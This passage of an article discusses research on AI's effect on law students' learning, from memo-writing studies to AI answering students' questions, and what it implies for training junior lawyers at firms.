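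Students who used AI at the start wrote first memos that scored 50% to 70% higher, and finished sooner. The researchers had expected AI to weaken the students' understanding of the rule, but it did not. These students also did better when applying the rule without AI. Schwarcz told Law360 that AI had helped them understand the legal framework (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*).

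Another explanation is that these students had better notes. Everyone could consult their first memo during the third task, and the memos written with AI were much better. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment who started with agents had a similar advantage. The six questions are a cleaner test of learning, and they show that an hour or so of AI use did no harm, but not that it made anyone a better lawyer.

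This is still a more encouraging result than Shen and Tamkin's, whose programmers learned less when they used AI. The difference may be that Minnesota's students had to read what the AI wrote because they needed it for the next assignment, whereas a programmer can move on as soon as the code runs. If so, firms could protect juniors' learning by making them explain or reuse AI's work. For example, an associate who used AI to write a memo could have to defend it to a partner without notes.

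In the last task, students with weak memos usually improved them with AI, but some with strong memos made theirs worse, perhaps because they had only 20 minutes and accepted changes they should have rejected. An excellent associate who runs all their documents through AI at the end of a long day could make them worse too.

AI may also help as a teacher. Salinas et al. (2026) asked law professors to compare answers to students' questions without regard to who had written them. They preferred answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to those of other instructors about 76% of the time. A junior lawyer who is afraid to bother a partner could get a good explanation of the law from AI at any hour, but would still need the partner to explain why a particular client will accept a risk that most clients would refuse.

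Syed Asif Ali, a consultant to law firms in the Asia-Pacific region, told LSJ Online that juniors who used to learn their field by reviewing documents now learn it by fixing AI's mistakes. He thinks mid-level lawyers are worst placed, because they are too senior for the routine work and often not senior enough to make the final decisions. If he is right, firms may find it hardest to train lawyers in the years just before partnership, when they used to learn to manage other people's work.

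It will take years to find out how well any of this works. An associate who joined Ropes & Gray in 2025 will not normally be considered for partner until at least 2033, and the AI the firm is training its associates to use will have changed many times by then.
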